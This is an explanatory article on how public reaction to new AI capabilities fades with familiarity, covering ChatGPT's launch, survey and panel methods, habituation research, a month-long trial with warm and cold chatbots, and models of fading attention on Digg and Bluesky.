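# How public reaction to new AI capabilities changes as novelty wears off

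## What people react to and how reactions are measured

Public reaction to artificial intelligence (AI) is what people do, feel and believe when an AI system does something that machines could not do before. They talk about it, worry about it, enjoy what it makes and sometimes mistake its work for a human's. Part of this reaction depends on novelty and fades with familiarity. How quickly that part fades, and what remains, affects how a society will receive the next capability.

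The first reaction to ChatGPT is well recorded. OpenAI opened the chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language, to the public on 30 November 2022.

### The first weeks of ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect feedback. It acknowledged that the chatbot was often long-winded, could give plausible but wrong answers, and could fail a question but answer it correctly after a slight rewording. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early in 2022, and an older relative, GPT-3, had already caused some excitement in 2020. The capability was therefore not all that new at launch, but a free web page where anyone could try it was.

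Roose (2022) reported in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, a New York Times column from ChatGPT's second week, that more than a million people had signed up in five days. Hundreds of screenshots circulated on Twitter (now X), including a verse in the style of the King James Bible about getting a peanut butter sandwich out of a VCR. Many educators predicted the end of homework, and some commentators the end of white-collar work. The moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily barred answers written with ChatGPT because wrong or incomplete ones had flooded the site. Roose ended the column with "We are not ready." That same month, Lopez quoted Roose in *ChatGPT is Social Medias Newest Star* calling the launch the moment when "a technology people had heard about finally became real to them".

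People react mostly to releases, the public launches of AI models or features that let them see or use a capability for the first time. They react much less to a capability that only researchers know about. The response also varies a lot between releases. For example, DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, set off considerably less discussion than ChatGPT. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) suggests some likely reasons: more jobs involve writing than drawing, people often find AI text harder to tell from human work than AI images, and Microsoft's backing drew extra attention to ChatGPT.

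For *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) collected English-language tweets about ChatGPT from 5 to 7 December 2022, days after its release. They removed duplicates, sorted the remaining 10,732 tweets into nine topics by computer, and labelled a hundred tweets per topic by hand. Most of the labelled tweets were positive, especially those about programming and about writing jokes and stories. There was limited worry about misuse, especially in education. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports the positive share as 83% and finds a similar tone in mainstream headlines.

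Yet Rauchfleisch and colleagues, who gathered 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users up to 1 February 2023, classed only 30.6% as positive and 51% as neutral. Both teams studied tweets about ChatGPT's launch, but Haque and colleagues covered three days and only English, while Rauchfleisch and colleagues covered two months and many languages. Rauchfleisch and colleagues also used an OpenAI model to label the tweets, and its labels matched a human checker's 87% of the time. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

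### Four reactions and their measures

Public reaction includes several things that have to be measured in different ways. One is attention, which is how much people search for, read, post or talk about something in a given period. Researchers usually measure it by counting searches and posts. On 10 December 2022 a Twitter user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and art directors protested. Every angry reply counts towards attention as much as an admiring one.

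Alarm is the concern or fear people report about what AI may do, so it is measured by survey. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether AI's impact on society over the next twenty years would be positive or negative, and whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Answers to such questions don't show how much AI is on people's minds, since a person may tell an interviewer that AI is moving too fast and not think of it again for a month. Measuring salience, which is how high a matter ranks among people's concerns when nobody prompts them, requires an open question, such as what the country's biggest problem is.

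The usual measures of interest in AI-made content are views, which show what people choose to look at, and ratings, which show how much they like it. Experimenters measure detection skill, the ability to tell AI-made from human-made content, by showing people a mixture of both and asking which is which. They include both kinds because someone who calls everything fake will catch every fake without having any skill. Psychologists call this tendency to favor one answer response bias, and they separate it from skill when they score the test.

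The four can change at different rates within one person. A teacher in 2022 might have laughed at the sandwich verse for a week, posted about ChatGPT for two weeks, worried about essays for years, and ended up no better at spotting a machine-written one. Someone who counted only her posts would have concluded that she had got used to ChatGPT.

User numbers are a different kind of figure again. They count the people who have met the thing, whatever those people made of it.

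### Two clocks

Novelty wears off for individuals with repeated exposure, as they go from their first conversation with a chatbot to their tenth and their thousandth. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Novelty also wears off for the public as a whole in the months and years after a release.

How long a product has been available and how new it is to a particular user can differ, because people first try it at different times. According to Pew Research Center, 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. About three in five of those who had used it by 2026 had therefore not yet tried it in 2023. Among adults under 30, 33% had already used it in 2023. Among those aged 65 and over, the share was 4% in 2023 and reached 19% only in 2026, so ChatGPT was still new to many older users when many people in their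 twenties had been using it for years.

Worldwide the growth is steeper. A Chinese retrospective on the fourth anniversary, 凤凰网's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), traces the weekly user figures OpenAI announced from 100 million in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that these figures may count one person more than once if they have several accounts or devices. But double counting would have to be enormous to account for a twelvefold rise.

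The number of public posts about a chatbot depends partly on how many people are discovering it. The total can therefore stay flat while individuals lose interest quickly, and it can fall without anyone losing interest faster. Suppose everyone who discovers the chatbot posts about it ten times in the first month and then never again. If a hundred people discover it every month, they make a thousand posts a month. If the number of newcomers then drops to fifty a month, posts fall by half, although each newcomer is as excited as the early ones were.

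OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracks use by time since signup and by calendar date. In a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample excluded accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days, so it covers only people who took to ChatGPT at least a little. OpenAI also counted weekly users by region since July 2023 and found the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia. Both series measure use, and a person can use a tool more while talking about it less, which is roughly what happens when a tool becomes routine.

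### Why a falling line can mislead

If a chart shows a reaction weakening from one year to the next, familiarity is one possible explanation, but other things will have changed over the same period.

The AI itself changes while reactions to it are being measured. OpenAI has added a note to ChatGPT's launch announcement saying that it "has evolved substantially since then", so people who rate ChatGPT in 2026 are rating a different product from the one launched. This can distort a trend in either direction. If people score worse on a real-or-fake test than others did two years earlier, people may have become worse at spotting fakes, or the fakes may have improved. If users become more enthusiastic over time, improvements to the product may be hiding boredom. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes the rising activity of ChatGPT user groups both to improved models and to people discovering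 new uses, and a count of messages sent cannot separate the two.

The people reacting also change. The first users were an unusual group, and the most common occupations among the tweeters Haque and colleagues studied were software practitioner, academic and student. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that early users were also disproportionately male, but that the gap has since narrowed greatly. According to OpenAI research reported in The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, around 80% of users had typically masculine first names in late 2022 and early 2023, but by June 2025 52% had typically feminine ones. More than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media* summarises a study of 300,000 early tweets by Leiter and colleagues, which found that English tweets were positive overall and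 tweets in other languages were more negative. If that difference lasted, average opinion worldwide would become more negative as speakers of other languages joined, even if nobody changed their mind.

Something similar seems to have happened on Twitter in the first two months, when the conversation grew more critical. Rauchfleisch and colleagues inferred users' occupations from their profiles. They found that people whose jobs require programming tended to join early, while people whose jobs require a lot of writing joined later and were less likely to post anything positive. The researchers conclude that the tone soured because more sceptical people joined, not because early users changed their minds. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They found that users who joined later had a slightly less positive stance on average, whereas a direct test would compare the same person's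 tweets from December and January. They could also identify occupations for fewer than a third of the users, and they acknowledge that Twitter does not represent the general population.

Changes in question wording can also make trends harder to measure. From 2023 to 2025, Pew asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" only of people who had heard at least a little about it. In 2026 the question also covered other chatbots, and Pew's chart marks the change with a dotted line. Some of the rise from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026 may come from the new wording, but the size of that effect is unknown. Keeping the wording fixed can also cause problems, because a question written for the chatbots of 2022 may fit later systems badly. Hillygus and Snell (2017) treat the choice between keeping a questionnaire constant and updating it as one of the main difficulties of surveys that run for years.

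### Panels and repeated surveys

Survey researchers follow opinion over time in two main ways. In a repeated survey, as the UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* defines it, they ask a different sample of people the same or similar questions each time. In a panel, which the guide calls a longitudinal survey, they go back to the same people.

How reactions are measured can determine whether a researcher finds a decline. Suppose that in a chatbot's first year, half its users are like Ana and half are like Ben. By the third year, two more groups of the same size have joined, one of people like Carla and one of people like Dan. Each person rates their enthusiasm out of ten, and nobody's rating ever changes.

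| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 |
| Carla | not yet a user | 3 |
| Dan | not yet a user | 5 |
| Average of all users | 8 | 6 |

A repeated survey of users would show that enthusiasm had dropped by a quarter, while a panel that began with Ana and Ben would show no change. Both results are correct, but only the panel result is evidence about whether the novelty has worn off for anyone. A repeated survey can also miss changes in individuals. If Ana's enthusiasm falls to 7 while Ben's rises to 9, the average stays at 8 and the survey detects no change. The encyclopedia entry *Longitudinal Research* distinguishes net change, the change in the total, from the gross change among individuals that it can conceal.

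Panels have defects too. A researcher who recruits only at the start misses Carla and Dan. Members also drop out, and if the bored ones leave, average enthusiasm rises even though nobody has become more enthusiastic. Answering questions about AI every few months may also make people notice AI more, an effect called panel conditioning. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) found that conditioning added no significant error to estimates from Pew's own panel, though the checks included topics like voting, and opinions about an unfamiliar technology may be easier to change. Pew's AI figures come from the same panel, but the published series gives a percentage of all adults for each year and does not follow individuals, so it is best treated as a repeated survey.

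### Novelty premium, floor and half-life

When a reaction fades with familiarity, the part that disappears, which existed only because the thing was new, is called the novelty premium. The floor is the level at which the reaction settles, and the half-life is the time the premium takes to fall by half.

Someone who sends friends twenty ChatGPT screenshots in the first week and eventually settles at four a week has a floor of four and an initial premium of sixteen. If the premium has a half-life of one month, the person sends twelve screenshots a week after one month (the floor of four plus half the premium) and eight after two. The total takes longer than a month to halve because only the premium shrinks.

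The floor that a reaction settles to can be high, and some reactions may have no novelty premium at all. Alarm, for example, could hold steady or grow as people learn more. Researchers can't estimate the floor from the first few weeks, while the premium is still shrinking. A single half-life also assumes that the premium shrinks by the same fraction in every equal period, which is only one of several decay formulas that researchers fit. It also requires a starting date, such as the release or a person's first conversation. These dates differ for almost everyone, and they are more than three years apart for someone who first tried ChatGPT in February 2026.

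## Habituation and the processes mistaken for it

A reaction to AI can drop to a low, steady level for several reasons, including habituation. Rankin et al., in *Habituation revisited* (2009), define habituation as the weakening of a response with repetition that isn't caused by sensory adaptation or muscle fatigue. Researchers have not always distinguished it from similar processes. According to the review *Habituation to pain*, they have also called it adaptation, extinction, fatigue and, in exercise research, a practice effect.

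Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, illustrate habituation with a cat and a bell. The cat turns its head when the bell first rings, but after many rings it mostly stops turning. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn its head again. Psychologists call this return of the old response after a different stimulus dishabituation. It shows that the cat's neck was not too tired to turn. The cat's ears had not stopped working either, because recordings from the first relay in the hearing pathway show the same electrical activity for the ignored bell as for the new one.

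### What counts as habituation

In 1966 Thompson and Spencer reviewed experiments on many kinds of animal and listed nine features of habituation. Rankin et al. met in 2007 to go over the list. They changed only a few features substantially and added a tenth, that some of the effects can last for hours, days or weeks.

A habituating response usually shrinks by about the same fraction with each repetition and then levels off. Forecasters who use a half-life assume the same curve, but they have to count weeks or months, while laboratory researchers count repetitions. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly recovers, but it fades faster in the next round. The response declines faster when stimuli are frequent or weak, and it may not visibly decline when they are very strong. Some of the effect carries over to similar stimuli. An interruption can revive the response, but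 it works less well each time researchers repeat it.

If people habituate to AI-made pictures in a phone feed, someone who sees one every few minutes should lose interest sooner than someone who sees one a week. Two weeks away from the app should restore some of that interest. A startling video in the feed should make the next ordinary picture a little more interesting than the one before the video.

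Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, showed the main features of habituation in people. They played 24 students ten identical tones, then one of a different pitch, then the original tone again, all 13 to 15 seconds apart. They measured the students' skin conductance, which rises briefly when something catches a person's attention. Responses shrank over the first ten tones, rose for the different one, and were larger when the original tone returned than they had been for the tenth. In one round the students also had to count the tones, and their responses were larger throughout. A stimulus that matters to someone can apparently keep more of its effect, so a professional illustrator and a casual scroller may get used to AI images differently.

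A fast decline in response does not always last. Weak stimuli in quick succession produce the steepest fall while an experiment is running. But Davis and Egger describe experiments in which researchers afterwards gave all the animals the same test, and those that had received strong or widely spaced stimuli showed the larger drop. This is only an analogy, but if people reacted to AI as the startled animals did to these stimuli, a stream of trivial novelties would bore them quickly with little lasting effect, while a few big releases far apart would make them harder to impress later.

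### Why some reactions grow first

Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitisation. In *Habituation* (1970), Groves and Thompson proposed that a repeated stimulus starts two independent processes, one that weakens the response and one that strengthens it. An observer sees only the net effect. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* traces the weakening process to the pathway between the particular stimulus and the response, and the strengthening process to a "state system" that sets the animal's general level of arousal. A gentle touch tends to produce habituation, and a forceful one sensitisation.

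Suppose an animal's response to a loud bang is 10. By the second bang, habituation has reduced the response by 2, but sensitisation, or heightened arousal, has added 5, so the response is 13. Sensitisation may fade sooner than habituation, in which case the response in a later session drops below 10. Stahlman et al. (2011) describe intense or unpleasant stimuli as likely to produce sensitisation first and habituation afterwards.

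A scam call in a relative's cloned voice is a strong stimulus in this sense, while a comic verse by a chatbot is a weak one. The person who receives the call may be suspicious of the next ten calls, including harmless ones. Even if a survey finds more alarm a month after a frightening incident, that alarm could still fade later as people habituate.

Groves and Thompson also thought that dishabituation was a form of sensitisation, since the mouse excites the cat, which then responds to everything. Steiner and Barry tested this by checking whether the students whose general arousal rose most after the odd tone also showed the greatest recovery in their response to the ordinary one. The correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.17) and not statistically significant, so they concluded that the odd tone interrupts habituation itself. With only 24 students, they could easily have missed a modest link,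 and Schmid, Wilson and Rankin (2015), in *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function*, call it debatable how far the result extends to other senses and pathways. If dishabituation needs arousal, only an exciting or alarming AI release should revive interest in older capabilities, but if it needs only an interruption, a release that is merely different might be enough.

### Fatigue, learning, sameness and disappointment

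Someone who rates two hundred AI images in an evening may score the last fifty low because she is tired, not because she has habituated. A night's sleep would restore her response in either case, so a better test is to show her something quite different straight away, such as a short film. If she is tired, she will rate the film low too. If she has habituated to AI images, she should rate the film well, and she may rate the next image slightly higher than the ones before it.

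Researchers use the same test to rule out a full stomach. People who have stopped working for one food start again when a new food appears, and people eat more in front of a television, which seems to act as the mouse did for the cat. A thirsty rat that stops working for water may simply have drunk enough, but animals also lose interest in working for a light, where fullness cannot be the reason. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that all rewards, including smiles and praise, become somewhat less effective with repetition. A user who stops asking a chatbot for interview tips after getting the job is more like the rat that has drunk enough.

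Learning is harder to separate from habituation, because psychologists regard habituation as a simple form of learning. Still, getting used to something is different from finding something out about it. A student may admire a chatbot's essay until she discovers that two of its references don't exist. To test whether the discovery or the repetition reduced her admiration, an experimenter could tell a newcomer about the false references before his first try. If he starts out as unimpressed as she has become, repetition was not needed. Learning can also strengthen a reaction, as users find out what a tool is good for. Practice at telling real images from fake ones might build a skill while interest in the images falls.

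People may also tire of AI-made pictures because so many of them look alike. This overlaps with habituation, since a habituated response carries over to similar stimuli, but it matters whether people have got used to AI pictures in general or to one glossy style. An experimenter could show one group AI pictures in widely varying styles and another group human illustrations as uniform as typical AI pictures. If people tire of the uniform human work as fast as they tire of typical AI pictures, but don't tire of the varied AI work, sameness is the cause, and a generator with a wider range could revive their interest.

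Disappointment can reduce enthusiasm after a single use. For example, a man who has read that chatbots will replace accountants may lose his enthusiasm when he asks one to do his tax return and finds two mistakes. To detect disappointment, researchers need to ask people what they expect before they first use the technology. If disappointment is the cause, enthusiasm should fall most among people with the highest expectations and hold steady or even rise among those who expected little. A change in standards can also lower ratings without repeated use, for instance when a new model makes last year's look poor.

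### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomised trial that can separate some of these processes. In the language model Llama 3.1 70B, they found a direction in the internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it writes) that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows signs of investing in the user. By adding or subtracting this direction while the model ran, the researchers made five versions, from cold and formal at −1, through the unaltered model at 0, to very warm at +1.

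The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Each person talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, with a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. After each of the twenty conversations, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was. About 91% of those who started finished the final session, and dropout did not differ between the versions, so the trends are unlikely to come from bored people leaving.

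Kirk and colleagues compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones. In the first conversation people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth the lead was 4 points. It is tempting to say that seven points of novelty wore off, but both sides of the comparison moved. Between the first and twentieth conversations there are nineteen steps, which gives these totals:

| | Change in engagingness per session | Change over nineteen steps |
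|---|---|---|
| Warm versions | −0.17 | −3.2 |
| Cold versions | +0.19 | +3.6 |
| Warm lead over cold | −0.36 | −6.8 |

The gap closed by 0.36 points each session. About 47% of that, or 0.17 points, came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest came from people coming to like the cold versions more. Habituation to warmth therefore explains at most a little under half of the narrowing, if the slopes are taken at face value. But the slopes may also reflect reactions to the daily routine. If growing ease with the routine raised everyone's ratings, the warmth itself lost more than 0.17 points of appeal per session, and if boredom with the routine lowered them, it lost less.

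Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because people who talked to the cold versions on the same schedule rated them higher as the month went on. Learning and disappointment are harder to exclude. Users may have learned that the model would respond warmly to anything they told it, and participants did report feeling less understood as the weeks passed, with a steeper fall for warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues reasonably call the decline habituation, but they did not test whether switching users to a different version partway through would restore the response, which would have helped separate habituation from these alternatives.

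The trial also leaves the floor uncertain. If the lead kept shrinking linearly, it would vanish after about eleven more conversations. If it shrank by a constant fraction per conversation towards zero, its half-life would be about thirteen conversations. If its floor were 3 points, the novelty premium would have halved three times, from 8 points to 1, and its half-life would be only about six conversations. Twenty conversations are too few to choose between these forecasts with much confidence.

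Ratings may not change steadily. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) compared how engaged people were with the AI companions they already had and with a new one the researchers gave them. The gap was 0.28 of a rating point in the first week, 0.70 in the second, 0.58 in the third and 0.28 again in the fourth, so measuring only the first and last weeks would have shown no change.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful on average, and the difference did not change significantly over the month. At first, people who discussed emotional matters found the model more engaging and likeable than those who discussed policy did, but those advantages wore away. Their helpfulness ratings also fell relative to the policy group's, by 0.28 points a session. Perceived usefulness can therefore fade too, at least when people use a model for emotional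 support.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone keeps opening an app she no longer enjoys.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations with the AI were over. The score rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and more steeply for warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it is probably a reaction to the ending. Participants who had used the warm versions also rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future about 6 points higher, while a single conversation with a warm version had no such effect a month later.

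At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate study who had interacted with the model only once, though the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies. The share who said goodbye did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions of the model, so the goodbyes may reflect a month of acquaintance more than warmth.

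The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Across all versions, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Both rose for 45%, both fell for 18%, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more, so liking rose for about 59%. This sorting counts a tiny rise the same as a large one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. The estimate was one more for every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

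In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They made the choice immediately afterwards, and the researchers acknowledge that the preference might not last. Repeated contact doesn't always lead to attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier work by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people had seven five-minute chats with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and did not regard it as a friend at the end.

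### A tool that grew more useful and images that went numb

*Not Just Novelty* (2024) tested whether people still value an AI tool after the excitement has passed. Twelve people with scientific or technical expertise used a GPT-4 system in ten sessions over three weeks to help them write the opening tweet of a thread explaining a technical topic to the public. Users took an average of 4.3 sessions to become familiar with the system. They rated its usefulness 5.47 out of 7 during that period and 6.32 afterwards. The researchers describe this as a 12.1% improvement, measured as a share of the seven-point scale, but it is about 16% relative to the starting rating.

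Most of the gain came from one feature, which let users see and rewrite the instructions that the system sent to the model. Ratings of the other features did not change. It seems that users learned to adapt the tool to their own purposes and that this benefit outweighed any loss of novelty. But the study had only twelve participants and no comparison group, so some of the rise could come from people growing fond of a tool they had spent three weeks on. The comparison of helpfulness in the Kirk trial also stayed steady, and together the two results suggest that novelty adds less to a tool's perceived usefulness than to its charm.

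*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began yearly surveys and interviews with 17 Chinese digital painters in 2021, and 13 were still taking part in 2025. Their reaction changed several times rather than simply fading. In 2021 they mostly treated image generators as toys. In 2022, when AI images filled their forums, many were angry, and their average rating of using AI in creative work fell from 2.2 to 1.2 out of 10. It rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024, as the images improved and clients and colleagues came to expect AI. Some painters described the better images as thrilling and frightening. By 2025 the rating had slipped to 7.6, and one painter told the interviewers, "I don't feel shocked anymore", and called the flood of images numbing.

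The numbness is what habituation would look like, but the same interviews also show signs of several of the other processes. Six painters complained in 2025 that AI images had become monotonous, and also that they were too perfect and lacked traces of handcraft. If the painters still respond to work with those traces, they have not tired of images in general, and they may have tired of a polished style more than of AI. The complaint that AI images all look the same had already appeared in 2022, when the images were much newer to the painters and the mood was hostile, so long exposure cannot be its only cause. The anger of 2022 could be sensitisation, disappointment, or a sensible response to a threat to the painters' income.

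Concern about copyright grew even as the shock faded. When Meng and colleagues asked painters whether the copyright and authorship of AI-made works needed clarifying, the average answer rose from 7.8 in 2021 to 9.6 in 2024 and stayed there. The same painters could be used to the pictures and more worried about who owned them. The sample is too small for precise estimates, and the paper lists one painter as having left after 2022 but includes quotations from that painter from 2025. The generators also improved enormously between the surveys, so these interviews can't show how the painters would have reacted to five years of the same images.

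### From a reflex to a whole public

The laboratory work justifies some modest expectations about AI. Reactions to mild, frequent things, such as AI pictures in a feed, should fade faster than reactions to rare, frightening ones. A break from exposure should restore some of the reaction. Researchers should not assume that people whose reaction has faded can no longer react, because something different may bring the reaction back.

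The laboratory results do not establish how quickly public reaction to AI fades. Steiner and Barry's tones were seconds apart, while major AI releases are weeks or months apart, and Schmid and colleagues report that the mechanisms of habituation differ with the time frame and the sensory pathway. Researchers have also mostly studied reflexes like startle, whereas an opinion about whether AI threatens jobs depends on reasons, and new evidence can change it at any time.

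*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that animals sometimes habituate to a stimulus only in a particular setting. This isn't a general rule, because other work summarised by Schmid and colleagues found that long-term habituation of startle in mice did not depend on the setting. If people's habituation to AI images depends on the setting, someone who no longer reacts to them on social media might still be startled to find one in a newspaper or a court file.

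Dishabituation is the return of a response to an old stimulus after a different one intervenes, as when a cat that has stopped reacting to a bell reacts to it again after a mouse runs past. People who flock to a new video generator are responding to a new stimulus, so their interest alone doesn't show that the release dishabituated the public. The public equivalent would be renewed interest in older image generators after the video generator came out, and total attention to AI can't show whether that happened.

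People who tire of a product may stop using it, and a survey of current users then misses them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, found that 108 of those who answered the second survey had stopped using it. People who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued.

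## Attention to a new AI release: how it fades and what revives it

Researchers can track attention more closely than most reactions because websites record the time of every post, search and vote. In 2007, two researchers at HP Labs used such records to measure how fast people lose interest in something new. Their formula is a good starting point for AI releases, although they studied news stories.

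### A formula for fading attention

Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, studied Digg, a news site where a million users submitted stories and voted for the ones they liked. Users called each vote a digg. A story that collected enough diggs quickly moved to the front page, where two forces worked against each other. The more people knew about a story, the more of them could pass it on, but the older it got, the fewer wanted to. Wu and Huberman combined the two in one line:

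Nₜ = (1 + rₜXₜ) Nₜ₋₁

Nₜ is the number of diggs after t minutes, and Nₜ₋₁ is the number a minute earlier. Xₜ, a random positive number, is the fraction by which the total would grow in that minute if the story were still fresh. The novelty factor, rₜ, starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0.

Suppose a story reaches the front page with 100 diggs and its novelty factor halves at every step:

| Step | Novelty factor | Random factor | Growth | New diggs | Total |
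|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% | 40 | 140 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 42 | 182 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 10% | 18 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 10% | 20 | 220 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.4 | 2.5% | 6 | 226 |

The story gains slightly more diggs in step 2 than in step 1, even though its novelty has halved, because more people know about it and it gets a better random draw. The best draw comes in step 4 but adds only 20 diggs, compared with the 80 it would have added in step 1. If novelty had not faded, the same draws would have taken the story to about 790 diggs.

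Because new attention builds on the attention a story already has, early luck matters a lot and the final totals are very uneven. In the distribution Wu and Huberman fitted to almost 30,000 front-page Digg stories, the typical story ended with about 700 diggs, and one in forty passed 2,500.

To estimate the novelty factor, rₜ, the researchers followed 1,110 stories minute by minute for a day and compared the average growth in each minute with the growth in the first. The factor dropped below 0.03 after three hours. They fitted a stretched exponential curve, with rₜ proportional to e^(−0.4 t^0.4), and reported a half-life of 69 minutes.

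That half-life is the time by which a story has used up half of all the novelty it will ever have (half the area under the curve), not the time the novelty factor takes to fall by half. According to the fitted formula, the factor falls to half its first-minute value by about minute 12, to a quarter by minute 42 and to an eighth by minute 96. Each halving takes longer than the one before, so assuming that they all take as long as the first would put the factor forty times too low by minute 96.

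Wu and Huberman also tested the model by comparing the stories' average growth with how much that growth varied between stories. The points lay roughly on a straight line, which they took as support. But their formula predicts a curve, because multiplying random growth by the novelty factor r multiplies its variance by r squared. A straight line would be more consistent with people sharing a story less often as its novelty fades, while each share still adds as much as before. This problem doesn't affect the estimates of the novelty factor, which use only averages.

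A bigger weakness is that stories usually left the front page after an hour or two, so some of what looks like boredom must be people no longer seeing the story. In the formula, the novelty factor also falls to zero and the story stops gaining diggs, which is reasonable for a headline but not for a product that people use every day.

In 2019 Cristian Candia and colleagues examined citations of academic papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and famous people. They found that attention falls quickly while people are still talking about something, then much more slowly once it depends mainly on written and other records. This second decline is so slow that for years attention can seem to have stopped falling.

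In 2019 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that collective attention rises and falls faster than it used to. On Twitter, for example, a hashtag that reached the top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They attribute the change to the growing amount of material competing for limited attention. If they are right, an AI release in 2026 could fade faster than ChatGPT did because more material competes with it, without people being any more used to AI.

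### DeepSeek's second launch

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its language model R1 on 20 January 2025. The company reported that R1 performed about as well as the leading closed models and had cost a small fraction as much to train. Machine-learning specialists noticed straight away, but public attention peaked a week later. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and that day the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value.

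*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) studied how 17 communities on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, responded to the release. Six were AI-related, such as AI researchers and activists for and against AI, and eleven were academic disciplines. Only the groups closest to AI practice, including AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, posted slightly more after 20 January. Posting in the other groups stayed mostly flat until the 27th.

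The researchers borrowed a model from epidemiology. A user starts out susceptible, becomes "infected" by posting about DeepSeek, and recovers after 24 hours without posting about it again. The rate at which a susceptible user joins in is

β × (number of engaged accounts the user follows) + μ

The first term covers people who pick up the topic from accounts they follow. The second, μ, covers people who react directly to outside news, and the researchers allowed it to jump for one day, 27 January. They summarised spread within a network with R₀, which epidemiologists use for disease. If R₀ is 0.74, a hundred people posting about DeepSeek lead to about 74 more, who lead to about 55 more, and the topic dies out unless more news arrives. If R₀ is above 1, the topic can grow for a while without outside news.

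Huynh and colleagues got reliable estimates for eleven groups. The rate of direct reaction on 27 January was between 19 and 505 times its ordinary level, and R₀ at the peak ranged from 0.74 among geneticists and biotechnologists to 1.81 among pro-AI activists. Groups that reacted strongly to the news didn't reliably have a high R₀. Pro-AI and anti-AI activists reacted almost equally (112 and 110 times the ordinary rate), but R₀ was 1.81 for the pro-AI group and 1.08 for the anti-AI group. The pro-AI group also peaked a day and a half later and took longer to lose interest. How quickly attention fades therefore seems to depend on the group as well as on how striking the news was.

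Sociologists and anthropologists had the largest ratio, reacting at 505 times their ordinary rate, but only 2.7% of them posted about DeepSeek. They had hardly mentioned the company before, so a few posts produced a large ratio. AI researchers had the smallest ratio of the eleven groups, 19, but 10.7% of them posted.

Several of the R₀ estimates could be too high. The model can't represent someone who stops posting and then comes back, so it counts that person as a new participant, and in one group it overestimated the number of participants by a factor of 2.4. The researchers give no margins of error, so the true values may be below 1 for groups estimated just above it, such as anti-AI activists (1.08) and economists (1.03). Most groups peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January, but part of that delay comes from counting a user as engaged for a full day after posting.

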